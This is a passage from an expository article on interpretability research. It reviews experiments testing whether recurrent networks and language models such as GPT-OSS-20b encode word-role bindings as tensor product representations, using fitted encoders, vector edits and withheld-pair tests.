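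In groups of three, the model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism for the last word and on the reflexive mechanism for the first. The direction of a transformer's attention helps explain this, because a word's vector can't include information from later words. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can contain information about Tim, but not vice versa. The model can therefore use the name to find "tea" when asked "What does Tim love?", but it needs another route to "Tim", such as a pointer, when asked "Who loves tea?"

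A pointer to "pie" is easy to confuse with the answer "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the swap with "cod", an answer that did not occur in the original passage. The model did not output "cod" when they swapped the vector before retrieval, but it did when they swapped it one layer later. The earlier vector apparently contained a pointer to a word that was not in the original passage.

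They then fitted a formula that adds up the effects of the three mechanisms, with a wide peak around the position and sharp peaks for the other two. On a scale from 0 to 1, its similarity to the model's answer probabilities averaged 0.95. A formula using only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every answer the same probability. The probabilities were averaged over 150 swaps for each combination of positions, so the 0.95 does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The general pattern held in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

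Adding 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and left almost no positional information in the first half of the list, except in the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

### When addition is enough

The evidence for added markers is compatible with tensor products elsewhere in the same model. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, each token's vector contains one word and one marker, and the model uses attention to find matching markers. The model does not have to add several pairs into one vector, so it can keep track of which filler belongs to which role without multiplication.

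Take the earlier vectors for "cats" [1, 2], "dogs" [3, −1], subject [1, 0] and object [1, 1]. As a code for one pair, addition works well. "Cats" as subject is [2, 2], and "cats" as object is [2, 3]. Adding two pairs destroys the information:

- "Cats chase dogs": [2, 2] + [4, 0] = [6, 2]
- "Dogs chase cats": [4, −1] + [2, 3] = [6, 2]

If each filler fᵢ is added to its role rᵢ, the sum over all pairs is Σfᵢ + Σrᵢ, which contains the fillers and the roles but not their pairing. For digit sequences of a fixed length, Σrᵢ is always the same, so the additive code is a bag of words plus a constant. Since bag-of-words roles failed on the networks that copied digits, addition cannot explain those networks.

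A nonlinear step before the sum can preserve the pairing of fillers with roles. If a network squares every entry of each pair's code before adding the codes, "cats chase dogs" becomes [4, 4] + [16, 0] = [20, 4], and "dogs chase cats" becomes [16, 1] + [4, 9] = [20, 10]. The two sums now differ because (f + r)² = f² + 2fr + r², where the middle term contains the entry-by-entry product that Gayler used for binding. The feed-forward networks in a transformer are nonlinear, so a model could add a marker to each word first and turn the result into a product later.

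For a single pair, a good fit cannot separate addition from multiplication, because f + r is itself a linearly transformed tensor product representation. To see this, append a 1 to both vectors. "Cats" becomes [1, 2, 1] and subject becomes [1, 0, 1]. Their outer product has these rows:

- [1, 0, 1]
- [2, 0, 2]
- [1, 0, 1]

The first two entries of the last column are the filler vector f for "cats", and the first two entries of the last row are the role vector r for subject. A matrix W that adds these two vectors and ignores the other entries gives f + r = [2, 2]. A tensor product encoder can learn the extra 1s as part of its filler and role vectors, so it can fit an additive code as well as a multiplicative one.

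Comparing the same two fillers in different roles distinguishes addition from the outer product. With addition, replacing "cats" with "dogs" changes the code by the same vector whether the word is subject or object, whereas with the outer product the change is (dogs − cats) ⊗ r, which depends on the role. A researcher can also fit a purely additive encoder and measure how much worse it does than the full tensor product. The additive encoder should fail on vectors with several pairs if the fillers can swap roles.

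The binding tasks rarely include sentences in which two words swap roles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew the words for each role from separate sets, such as names and foods, and Feng and Steinhardt paired names with countries. The vector for "pie" in "Ann loves pie" may well contain both words, but a plain sum would be unambiguous there because only Ann can be the one who loves. These experiments therefore test how models keep one pair apart from another. Comparing "Ann loves Joe" with "Joe loves Ann" would test whether a model also represents who loves whom.

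### Positions stored as magnitudes

A different challenge came from recurrent networks, which must keep a whole sequence in one vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of one to nine symbols from a set of 30. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 units, and even the smallest repeated 95% of the sequences correctly.

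Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate part of the hidden state for each position. They trained a rotation of the vector and assigned each of the resulting dimensions to at most one position. If this was right, copying the dimensions for the third position from another sequence would change only the third symbol. Next they tried the same with pairs of neighbouring symbols. Neither method worked in the smallest networks, where they noticed that the gates closed gradually over the course of the sequence, so each new symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale. This led to a third method, which replaces symbol A at position j with B by adding a multiple of the difference between two learned vectors:

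h′ = h + s_j (e_B − e_A)

Here s_j is the scale for position j. The percentages of edits that produced the intended output were:

| Method | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate dimensions for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Different scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

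They called the third kind of code an onion, because the network can recover the symbols by peeling off one layer at a time. They presented it as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode everything as directions in vector space.

Decimal notation works in much the same way. The single number 2.17 can hold the digits 2, 1 and 7 at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. No linear readout can return the middle digit, because it would have to give the same answer for 2.17 and 3.17, which means multiplying the number by zero. But subtracting the 2 and multiplying the remaining 0.17 by ten gives 1.7, and the 1 can then be read off.

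Writing such a code takes only linear steps, although reading it takes nonlinear ones. For example, the number 2.17 is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.01, which is a tensor product representation whose role vectors have only one entry each. These role vectors are not linearly independent, so Smolensky's exact unbinding is impossible. If the scale also differs from unit to unit, the code uses entry-by-entry multiplication, which is still a linear transformation of the outer product. The edit that Csordás and colleagues used has the same form as constituent surgery. It succeeded in 83% to 95% of cases, which is evidence that the hidden state is roughly a sum of scaled symbol vectors. Their finding therefore counts against linear unbinding much more than against tensor products.

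Zhang Enyan and McCoy made a related reply in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols and found that linear probes could not always identify the symbols from the encodings of the GRUs and LSTMs. For the GRU that reversed sequences, a probe identified the last symbol every time but identified the first symbol, which the network had to output last, only 59% of the time. Yet when they replaced the encoder's vectors with those of a tensor product encoder, the GRUs and LSTMs still produced at least 99.9% of the sequences correctly. An encoding can therefore be close to a tensor product representation even when linear probes cannot reliably decode it.

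This answers the objection in principle, but the experiment did not include the networks that prompted it. Zhang Enyan and McCoy's networks had 256 units, and Csordás and colleagues could already edit neighbouring pairs in networks of that size with 97% accuracy by a linear method. The onion was the only explanation that worked for networks with 48 and 64 units. These smaller networks also had a harder task. The smallest had to store nine symbols from a set of 30, or about 44 bits of information, in 48 numbers. Zhang Enyan and McCoy's networks had 256 numbers to store six symbols from a set of 20, or about 26 bits.

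Their encoders, with 64 entries in each filler and role vector, were also flexible enough to fit atomic pair coding. So, as in the earlier tests on digits, the high substitution accuracy does not show that the pairs share parts.

The obvious next experiment is to fit tensor product encoders to the networks with 48 and 64 units. If the onion account is correct, the encoders should probably fit well, but they might not, because they are trained to minimise squared error. Symbols stored at a small scale contribute little to this error, so an encoder could reproduce most of the hidden state and still get those symbols wrong. Limiting the role vectors to one or two entries would also test whether each symbol has the same code at every position apart from its scale.

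## Replacing language model representations with tensor products

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues published the first large test of tensor product encoders on language models. They call the encoders DISCOVER models, but they used the same procedure as the 2018 experiments on digits. They trained an encoder to reproduce a target network's vectors, replaced those vectors with the encoder's output, and counted how often the network's final answer was entirely correct. They began with small networks that rearrange letters and ended with GPT-OSS-20b, a language model that performed arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks.

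### Letters in four kinds of network

The letter experiments extended the earlier ones to networks that do not read their input one item at a time. The inputs were lists of one to six letters, and the tasks were again copying, reversing and interleaving. For each task, the researchers trained ten copies of each of four kinds of network on 50,000 lists, and all of them learned the task almost perfectly. They then fitted an encoder to every copy with each of five role schemes (left-to-right, right-to-left, bidirectional, neighbours and bag of words), for a total of 600 encoders.

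Two of the four kinds, the GRU and the multi-layer perceptron, produce a single vector for the whole list. The multi-layer perceptron has no recurrence or attention and takes in all six positions at once. A standard transformer produces a vector for every letter, and its decoder can use all of them, so it may never have to put several letters into one vector. McCoy and colleagues therefore designed a fourth kind, the bottleneck transformer, whose decoder can use only the vector at the first position. Attention in its encoder works in both directions, so this vector can collect information from later letters. The vector has to contain the entire list for the network to solve the task.

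With bidirectional roles, the average substitution accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the other, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. Left-to-right roles mostly did better than right-to-left roles on copying and worse on reversing, and neither was adequate for most of the networks that interleaved. The bag of words failed on all three tasks. These results match the earlier ones for digits.

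The four kinds of network do not provide equally good evidence. The perceptron receives a separate block of ten numbers for each position, which is already a tensor product representation with left-to-right roles, in the form that Smolensky called semi-local. The analysed vector is computed from this input by linear steps followed by one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that last step, an encoder could have fitted the vector exactly, whatever the perceptron had learned. For the standard transformer, the researchers assumed that each vector contains one letter and its role, and a good fit to a single pair cannot show whether the two are combined by multiplication or addition. The GRU and the bottleneck transformer provide a better test, because they must combine up to six letters in 64 numbers and their architecture does not guarantee that the result is a sum of pairs.

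Such a fit can easily fail, because a tensor product with a given role scheme must satisfy strict equations, like those in the earlier tests on sentence encoders. With left-to-right roles, the code for (Q, M, Z) minus the code for (Q, S) plus the code for (V, S) must equal the code for (V, M, Z). Encoders with these roles did poorly on the GRUs that reversed lists, even though left-to-right positions would be a reasonable way to store a list.

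As a control, McCoy and colleagues trained the same kinds of network to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The bag of words now gave reasonable approximations, so its failure on the other tasks was not a defect of the method. But no role scheme fitted all the sorting networks closely. The best averages were 97.9% for the perceptron and the bottleneck transformer, 93.5% for the GRU and 87.1% for the standard transformer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may use tensor products only roughly, or may use roles that mix several kinds of information. Bidirectional roles still did better than the bag of words for most of the networks, which they take as a sign that some information about order remained. But bidirectional roles also record the length of the list, which may explain part of the advantage.

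### The vector at the full stop

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, but the full stop's vector may nearly serve as one. In the models that McCoy and colleagues studied, a token's vector contains nothing about later tokens, so the full stop's vector is the first that can represent the whole sentence. Earlier studies had reconstructed much of a text from the vectors of its punctuation marks, and found that these vectors contained information about whether a statement was true and whether its tone was positive.

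The researchers examined seven models whose weights are public: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12b and Qwen3-14b. They chose versions that could run on a single graphics processor, so the results do not cover the much larger commercial models. From each model they took the full stop's vector at five layers, from the first to the last. The text before it was of one of three kinds:

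- a list of three to five different nouns from a set of 300, such as "lion, trouble, kindness"
- a simple sentence such as "The spy helped the poet", with 80 possible nouns and 16 possible verbs
- a longer sentence of varying form, which could contain two clauses, a relative clause or a passive

None of these models has a decoder that reconstructs a sentence from the vector for its full stop, so McCoy and colleagues trained one for each model, layer and kind of text. Each decoder was a six-layer transformer that received only the full stop's vector and had to reproduce the preceding text word for word. The decoders reproduced every simple sentence correctly, for all seven models and all five layers. They typically reproduced more than 85% of the lists and more than 50% of the longer sentences, with a single wrong word counted as a failure.

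Before fitting tensor product encoders to the same vectors, they rescaled all entries to the same average and spread. Otherwise, a few entries that have very large values in language models but little effect on behaviour would have dominated the squared error. Because the rescaling is linear, W and b could include it without changing the form of the code. They then fitted the encoders and gave the approximations to the decoder, which had never been trained together with the encoders.

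Encoders with just three roles (subject, verb and object) gave perfect accuracy on the simple sentences. Any noun could be the subject or the object, so the decoder had to distinguish "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain". The experiments on binding IDs had rarely included such pairs, in which both sentences get the same representation if words and markers are simply added together.

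There are 102,400 possible simple sentences. The encoder builds their codes from at most 176 different vectors, one for each noun as subject, each noun as object and each verb, adding three per sentence. This is strong evidence that the part of the full stop's vector that the decoder reads is a sum of separate pairs. It isn't evidence that the pairs share parts, because the filler and role vectors had 100 entries each, enough to fit atomic pair coding.

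On lists, the approximations with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the models' own vectors. The alternative was to use the preceding noun as the role, so that "trouble" in the list above has the role "after lion". These roles also determine the order completely, since no noun occurs twice in a list, but the approximations that used them did much worse.

The longer sentences let McCoy and colleagues separate a word's place in the sentence from its grammatical position. Each syntactic role described the chain of grammatical relations connecting a word to the main verb, such as "adjective describing the subject of a time clause attached to the main verb". Bidirectional roles did substantially better than syntactic roles. This might have been because the decoder had to write the words in their original order, so they trained other decoders to write a grammatical analysis of the sentence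 instead, in two different notations. Bidirectional roles were still the best for both. They concluded that the full stop's representation mainly encodes the order of the words, from which a decoder can work out the grammar.

Jawahar and colleagues had found the opposite for BERT. The two results are compatible because they concern different models and different tokens. In a language model, the word vectors themselves may also contain information about grammar.

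### Approximations that work better than the originals

The decoder often reproduced the longer sentences much more accurately from the approximations than from the real vectors, although it was trained only on the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it was right 71% of the time with the real vectors and 96% of the time with the bidirectional approximations. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for Smolensky's limitivism. They think that the vectors at the full stop have the structure of a tensor product but realise it imperfectly, and that the decoder learns to rely on this structure, which the encoder supplies without noise.

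A decoder can be more accurate with an approximation than with the original vector. Suppose that one number in the vector averages 1 when the subject is "cats" and −1 when it is "dogs", with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. If both subjects are equally common, a decoder using this number does best by answering "cats" when the number is positive, which is right about 84% of the time. A tensor product encoder learns the two averages, because they minimise the squared error. Its input is the sentence itself, so it returns exactly 1 for "cats" and −1 for "dogs", and the decoder is always right.

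The encoder can thus restore a word that is no longer recognisable in the real vector. High substitution accuracy means that the decoder responds to the proposed pairs as expected, but the approximation may still be far from the real vector for any particular sentence. The remainder could be noise, or it could contain information that is irrelevant to the sentence's wording, such as what is likely to come next. Limitivism would therefore predict the improvement from 71% to 96%, but any code that combines a tensor product with something else could produce it. The improvement also occurred in a decoder that the researchers added, so it does not show that the language model itself would work better with cleaner vectors.

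### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

The final experiments did without a separate decoder. McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS and let the model itself produce the answer. They used only this model because the analysis took more than 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. It had to perform six tasks, shown here with simplified examples:

| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
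| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. |
| Code execution | A function that puts Q in front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The detective recognized the editor. | The detective recognizes the editor. |
| Questions | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

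The actual inputs were harder. Each coding problem defined two functions and two lists, in varying order, so the model had to keep track of which list was x and which was y. The sentences could contain adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses. To put "The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the editor" into the present tense, the model has to find the subject of each verb, because the correct forms are "recommends" and "recognizes" even though "astronauts" is plural. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of the problems in every other task.

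Every prompt began with instructions and at least one solved example. These were the same for all inputs in a task, so their vectors never varied and the researchers left them unchanged. They used a separate tensor product encoder for each of the 25 layers to replace the vectors of all later tokens in the prompt, including the full stop and the formatting marks after the sentence. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer one token at a time, and its attention heads used the replacement vectors.

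McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether a token's vector contains only that token or earlier ones as well, and whether its roles are general or specific to the task. They compared five schemes. In the passive task, the schemes assign these pairs to the vector for "helped":

| Role scheme | Pairs in the vector for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | "The", "spy" and "helped", all in the same role |
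| Bidirectional, current word only | "helped" as third and last so far |
| Bidirectional, all words so far | "The" as first and third-last, "spy" as second and second-last, "helped" as third and last |
| Task-specific, current word only | "helped" as verb |
| Task-specific, all words so far | "The" as subject article, "spy" as subject noun and "helped" as verb, each as it appears in the verb's vector |

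In the last scheme, a role combines the grammatical position of a word with the position of the token whose vector contains it. Let A be the article of the subject, S the subject noun, V the verb, B the article of the object and O the object noun, and let r(S, V) be the role of the subject noun in the verb's vector. The sums for three of the words are then:

- "spy": The ⊗ r(A, S) + spy ⊗ r(S, S)
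- "helped": The ⊗ r(A, V) + spy ⊗ r(S, V) + helped ⊗ r(V, V)
- "poet": The ⊗ r(A, O) + spy ⊗ r(S, O) + helped ⊗ r(V, O) + the ⊗ r(B, O) + poet ⊗ r(O, O)

Multiplying each sum by W and adding b gives the approximation. Within a layer, W, b and the filler vector for "spy" are the same for all tokens, and only the role of "spy" changes from one token to the next. The formulas for "The poet helped the spy" are the same except that "poet" and "spy" are swapped, with the roles left in place.

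Double roles let a word affect different tokens differently. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" probably influences the vector for "poet", which it describes, more than the vector for "spy". Double roles also resemble attention, in which an earlier token's influence depends on its key and the current token's query.

Other tasks required different kinds of positions. In arithmetic, a number's position includes whether it is the first, second or third number, whether it is negative, and which operators have occurred so far. In code, one position is "second element of the list y, which is the first list to be defined".

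Encoding all words so far with task-specific roles gave the best results on all six tasks. Average accuracy on each task was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, with the largest shortfall in arithmetic. Encoding only the current word with the same task-specific positions gave worse results, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that GPT-OSS combines several role-filler pairs in a single vector, although the design of a transformer does not require it to. Encoding all words so far with general bidirectional roles came close to the task-specific results on the three language tasks.

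These figures count correct answers, not how often the altered model agrees with the original. The two measures can differ considerably on syllogisms, where GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the answers wrong. Two systems that are each 76% accurate could make their mistakes on entirely different problems, and would then disagree on almost half of them. The measures are nearly the same on tasks where GPT-OSS is nearly always right.

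The arithmetic results also imply that GPT-OSS can do the multiplication while it produces the answer. The encoders replace the input's vectors in every layer with sums of separate contributions from the tokens. No such sum can contain the product of −6 and 3 in a form that a linear readout could recover, because the contribution of the 3 would have to depend on the other number. If the model normally does part of the calculation earlier, the approximation loses that part. This could be why the shortfall was largest in arithmetic, though the experiment did not test this.

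### More roles than the network needs

A successful encoder must contain everything in the target's vectors that the answer depends on, but it can also contain more. McCoy and colleagues assigned the same pairs to a token in all 25 layers, although they thought the layers probably encode different information. If some layer does not represent the subject's article in the vector for the object, its encoder can set the corresponding role vector to zero. The good results with "all words so far" therefore do not show that every vector contains every earlier word. Finding out which pairs are present would require removing roles until accuracy fell. They did not do this because they wanted to establish whether networks use tensor products at all, not which ones.

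A scheme with more roles also has more numbers to adjust, and might fit better for that reason alone. McCoy and colleagues compared the number of roles in the competing schemes:

| Experiment | Better scheme | Worse scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Bidirectional: 21 | Neighbours: 729 |
| Lists of nouns | Bidirectional: 12 | Preceding noun: 301 |
| Arithmetic | Task-specific: 185 | Bidirectional: 94 |
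| Syllogisms | Task-specific: 1,772 | Bidirectional: 1,956 |
| Code execution | Task-specific: 3,771 | Bidirectional: 1,329 |
| Code execution | Task-specific, current token only: 99 | Bidirectional: 1,329 |
| Passive and present tense | Task-specific: 1,130 | Bidirectional: 993 |
| Questions | Task-specific: 1,283 | Bidirectional: 1,038 |

More roles do not guarantee a better fit. The number of roles also cannot explain why left-to-right and right-to-left schemes for letters often produced very different results, since both have six roles. The comparisons with neighbours and preceding nouns are less convincing than they look, because a scheme with many roles has fewer training examples for each pair of filler and role. If the 100,000 training lists contained four nouns on average, the encoder encountered each noun in each bidirectional role about 110 times but each noun after each other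 noun only about three times, so the larger scheme may have failed for lack of data.

In five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the better scheme had more roles. This is a serious concern mainly for the language tasks, where the two schemes were close. For the passive and present-tense tasks, McCoy and colleagues also rely on experiments in which the effects of editing the vectors depended on sentence structure as well as word order.

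The encoders for GPT-OSS were large as well. Their filler vectors had 100 entries and their role vectors 50, so W had to map 5,000 numbers to the 2,880 entries of the model's vectors. That takes 14.4 million weights for each layer and 360 million for all 25, and every task had its own set. The formula is short, but most of the information it uses is in these fitted weights. The formula still restricts what the encoders can represent, because a thousand role vectors with 50 entries each cannot all be linearly independent.

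McCoy and colleagues showed how flexible a tensor product encoder can be by fitting one to a network whose encoding they knew. The network used atomic pair coding, giving each letter-role pair its own random vector and representing a list as the sum of these vectors. Only its decoder was trainable, and the network learned to copy more than 99% of lists correctly. The tensor product encoder still approximated it with high accuracy, and failed only when the test included pairs it had not encountered in training. A good fit on familiar pairs is therefore evidence that a network sums pair vectors, but testing whether those vectors are built from shared letter and role vectors requires new pairs.

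### Roles that researchers supply

McCoy and colleagues say they replaced a network's entire process for generating representations with a single equation. This is true once the roles are known, but the equation takes words already labeled with their correct roles. For GPT-OSS, those labels came from parsing programs that the researchers wrote for each task. Knowing that "spy" is the subject, or that a letter belongs to the list y, is a large part of understanding the input. GPT-OSS has to work this out from the text alone, and the equation does not explain how.

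The researchers supplied the roles because they wanted to study how a network represents features without the difficulties of determining which features it represents. ROLE had learned suitable roles for the small network trained on SCAN, but methods that search for features in large language models without such guidance raise many problems.

McCoy and colleagues could write the parsing programs because they chose simple inputs. Every arithmetic problem had one of two forms and used whole numbers from −9 to 9, and a small set of grammar rules generated the sentences. They point out that a simple symbolic program could solve all the tasks perfectly. But most tasks with ordinary language require statistical judgments that no known symbolic program makes as well as a neural network. The experiments do not show how much of a model's vectors a tensor product could reproduce when the text is a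 novel or a conversation.

As with the digits, even an excellent fit does not identify the binding operation. McCoy and colleagues do not regard this as a problem, since their hypothesis concerns what these schemes share: all of them bind by some form of multiplication and combine the pairs by addition.

They also do not claim that networks compute an outer product. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a feather's structure without studying how it grows. The experiments did not examine which parts of GPT-OSS produce such codes, how later layers process them, or how they develop during training.

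A small group of researchers has done most of this work, so independent confirmation would be valuable. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, from the same month, argues that tensor products can explain why several existing interpretability methods work, but McCoy is one of its two authors. When McCoy and colleagues published their results, they had released only part of their code.

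## Editing bindings and testing unseen pairs in language models

After replacing whole vectors, McCoy and colleagues edited single role-filler pairs in language models. They used constituent surgery, which Soulos and colleagues had tried on a small recurrent network. McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the codes for different pairs share parts, which replacement and surgery cannot show.

### Changing a word everywhere at once

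Editing a binding is simplest when a single vector contains the whole input. McCoy and colleagues changed letters in the vectors of their perceptrons, GRUs and bottleneck transformers, and the decoders almost always produced the right output for the altered list. In seven language models, they also changed one noun in the vector of the full stop that ended either a list of five nouns or a sentence with two clauses. For all seven, the decoder was nearly as accurate as with the original vectors.

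GPT-OSS requires many more changes, because its best role scheme assumes that each word is also encoded in the vectors of all later tokens. To turn "The spy helped the poet" into "The astronaut helped the poet", the researchers left the vector for "The" alone, since it comes before "spy". In each layer, they replaced the code for "spy" with the code for "astronaut" in the vectors for "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop, keeping the role that the subject noun has in each vector. With five tokens to edit in each of 25 layers, changing one word means editing at least 125 vectors.

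McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each. On average, GPT-OSS gave the right answer for the altered input 90.3% of the time. For example, in −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the codes for 3 as the second number and added the codes for 8 in the same role, which changes the correct answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Such an edit cannot change a product already stored in later vectors, so GPT-OSS seems to do most of the multiplication while it produces the answer.

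Other edits kept the word and changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the codes for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the codes for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. When asked to put the sentence into the present tense, GPT-OSS should then write "The polite economists stop the tourists". Like LLaMA, GPT-OSS applies position information during attention rather than adding a position vector to each token, so the model must have learned the roles that the researchers edited.

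McCoy and colleagues describe these edits in detail:

| Task | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Replace a number | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Code | Replace a letter in a list | 99% |
| Code | Change how often a function repeats the list | 100% |
| Code | Call the other function | 95% |
| Code | Apply the function to the other list | 96% |
| Code | Move a letter from one list to the other | 95.0% |
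| Present tense | Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Present tense | Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Present tense | Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

These succeeded more often than average. If each row is one of the 31 types, the other 21 succeeded about 87% of the time. Still, some of the changes are substantial. For example, moving a relative clause from a singular noun to a plural one also requires GPT-OSS to change the ending of the clause's verb.

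The researchers then repeated the edits on only the affected word's vectors, leaving its traces in other tokens unchanged. Replacing a filler worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less well. They concluded that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly in the word's own vectors and spreads information about structure over many tokens. The replacement experiments had not shown whether GPT-OSS uses the traces in other tokens, but the poor results of the local role edits suggest that it uses at least some of them.

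### Sentence structure or word order

Roles based on word order had worked nearly as well as grammatical roles in the language tasks, so the edits might have succeeded by changing a word's place in the sequence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

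In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" makes it the eighth word instead of the fifth. But in the sentence that begins "The dancer behind", the adjective moves from a phrase describing the subject to the object, while in the other it moves from the object to a phrase describing the object. If GPT-OSS used only word order, the edit designed for one sentence should also work on the other.

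The researchers applied both edits to both sentences, and did the same with relative clauses and with moves in the opposite direction. Each cell gives the success rate for sentences with the phrase or clause attached to the subject, then for those with it attached to the object:

| Task | Phrase or clause | Adjective moves | Sentence's own edit | Other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
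| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100%, 94% | 3%, 0% |
| Passive | Relative clause | Later | 100%, 99% | 0%, 3% |
| Passive | Relative clause | Earlier | 100%, 100% | 53%, 7% |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100%, 100% | 3%, 7% |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Later | 98%, 100% | 4%, 38% |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 98%, 100% | 39%, 61% |

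Word order alone cannot explain these results, since the other sentence's edit almost always failed in 12 of the 16 cases. The experiment also controls for the surgery by showing that adding a similar vector is usually not enough. In the other four cases, all with relative clauses, the other sentence's edit worked 38% to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS may therefore use a mixture of grammatical and linear roles, a possibility McCoy and colleagues also raise for neural networks in general.

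### Pairs that the encoder never saw

All these edits would work equally well on a network with atomic pair coding. The surgery subtracts one vector for "spy as subject" and adds one for "astronaut as subject". This works whether or not the vector for "spy as subject" has anything in common with the one for "spy as object", as long as the encoder has learned both. Successful surgery shows that the network adds up codes for separate pairs and that these codes affect its behaviour, but not how the network builds them.

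To find out whether the target network builds its codes from shared parts, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs while training the tensor product encoder, then tested it on inputs containing them. Suppose the encoder's training sentences include "cats" as both subject and object but "dogs" only as object. If the network uses shared parts, the encoder can learn the vector for "dogs", [3, −1], from the sentences with "dogs" as object, and the subject vector, [1, 0], from the sentences with "cats" as subject. Their outer product, with the rows [3, 0] and [−1, 0], then correctly predicts the code for "dogs" as subject. If the network instead uses an unrelated vector for each pair, the encoder can't learn this code from the training sentences.

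A network may get some unseen pairs right by chance, even without shared parts. Suppose the encoder of a letter-copying network was never trained on A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. Given the list A, M, C, D, Q, W, the network can place M, Q and W correctly, which leaves three letters and three places. These letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a random arrangement is correct one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is 100% for one pair, 50% for two, about 4% for four and less than 1% for five. The test is therefore informative only with several withheld pairs. This baseline is generous, because it assumes that the decoder can identify the leftover letters.

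The size of the encoder causes another problem. Its vectors are often long enough to give every pair its own columns in W, and nothing would then train the columns for the withheld pairs. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the squared error:

λ (Σₖ ‖Fₖ‖ + Σₖ ‖Rₖ‖)

Fₖ is the list of the kth entries of all filler vectors, Rₖ is the same for the role vectors, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. An entry adds nothing to the penalty only if it is zero in every filler or every role, so training tends to set whole entries to zero. The vectors then have fewer entries in effect, and the pairs have to share more of W. The researchers chose λ using one group of withheld pairs and ran the final tests on another.

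The penalty made an enormous difference for some models. These are the substitution accuracies on the pairs used to choose λ:

| Vectors | Withheld pairs per input | Chance | Without penalty | With best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, full stop after a list | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1, full stop after a list | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 90% |
| OLMo-2, full stop after a list | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
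| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, code | 2 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, each of the three language tasks | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The final tests gave similar results. All seven language models were well above chance for both lists and sentences, except at the first layer in some cases. When more pairs were withheld, GPT-OSS was well above chance on every task except arithmetic. Among the networks that rearranged letters, the only exception was the standard transformer that interleaved them, although results for some of the others varied considerably between training runs.

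The two exceptions are hard to interpret. The encoder for the interleaving transformer was perfect on the pairs used to choose λ (B in second place and E in fifth), so the problem may be limited to particular letters or positions. In arithmetic, the encoder had only the digits 0 to 9 to learn from, and each position was missing three of them. It may have had too little data, or GPT-OSS may encode numbers less systematically than nouns. McCoy and colleagues point out that a poor result could come from noise or other extraneous factors, whereas a result well above chance is difficult to explain without shared parts.

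They checked this reasoning by comparing two networks, one with atomic pair coding and one with a tensor product encoder. The method had already failed on withheld pairs in the atomic network. They left both encoders at their random starting values, because training might have made even the atomic codes systematic. The method generalised well to withheld pairs in the tensor product network.

This is the best evidence so far against atomic pair coding in trained networks, though in some cases the architecture explains part of the result. The perceptron's input is already a tensor product representation. GPT-OSS starts with the same vector for a word wherever it occurs, and its attention heads apply the same matrices to every token. As McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, the networks may also use some atomic codes alongside the systematic ones. The test also can't distinguish multiplication from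 addition when a vector contains only one pair.

### Compositional codes without compositional generalisation

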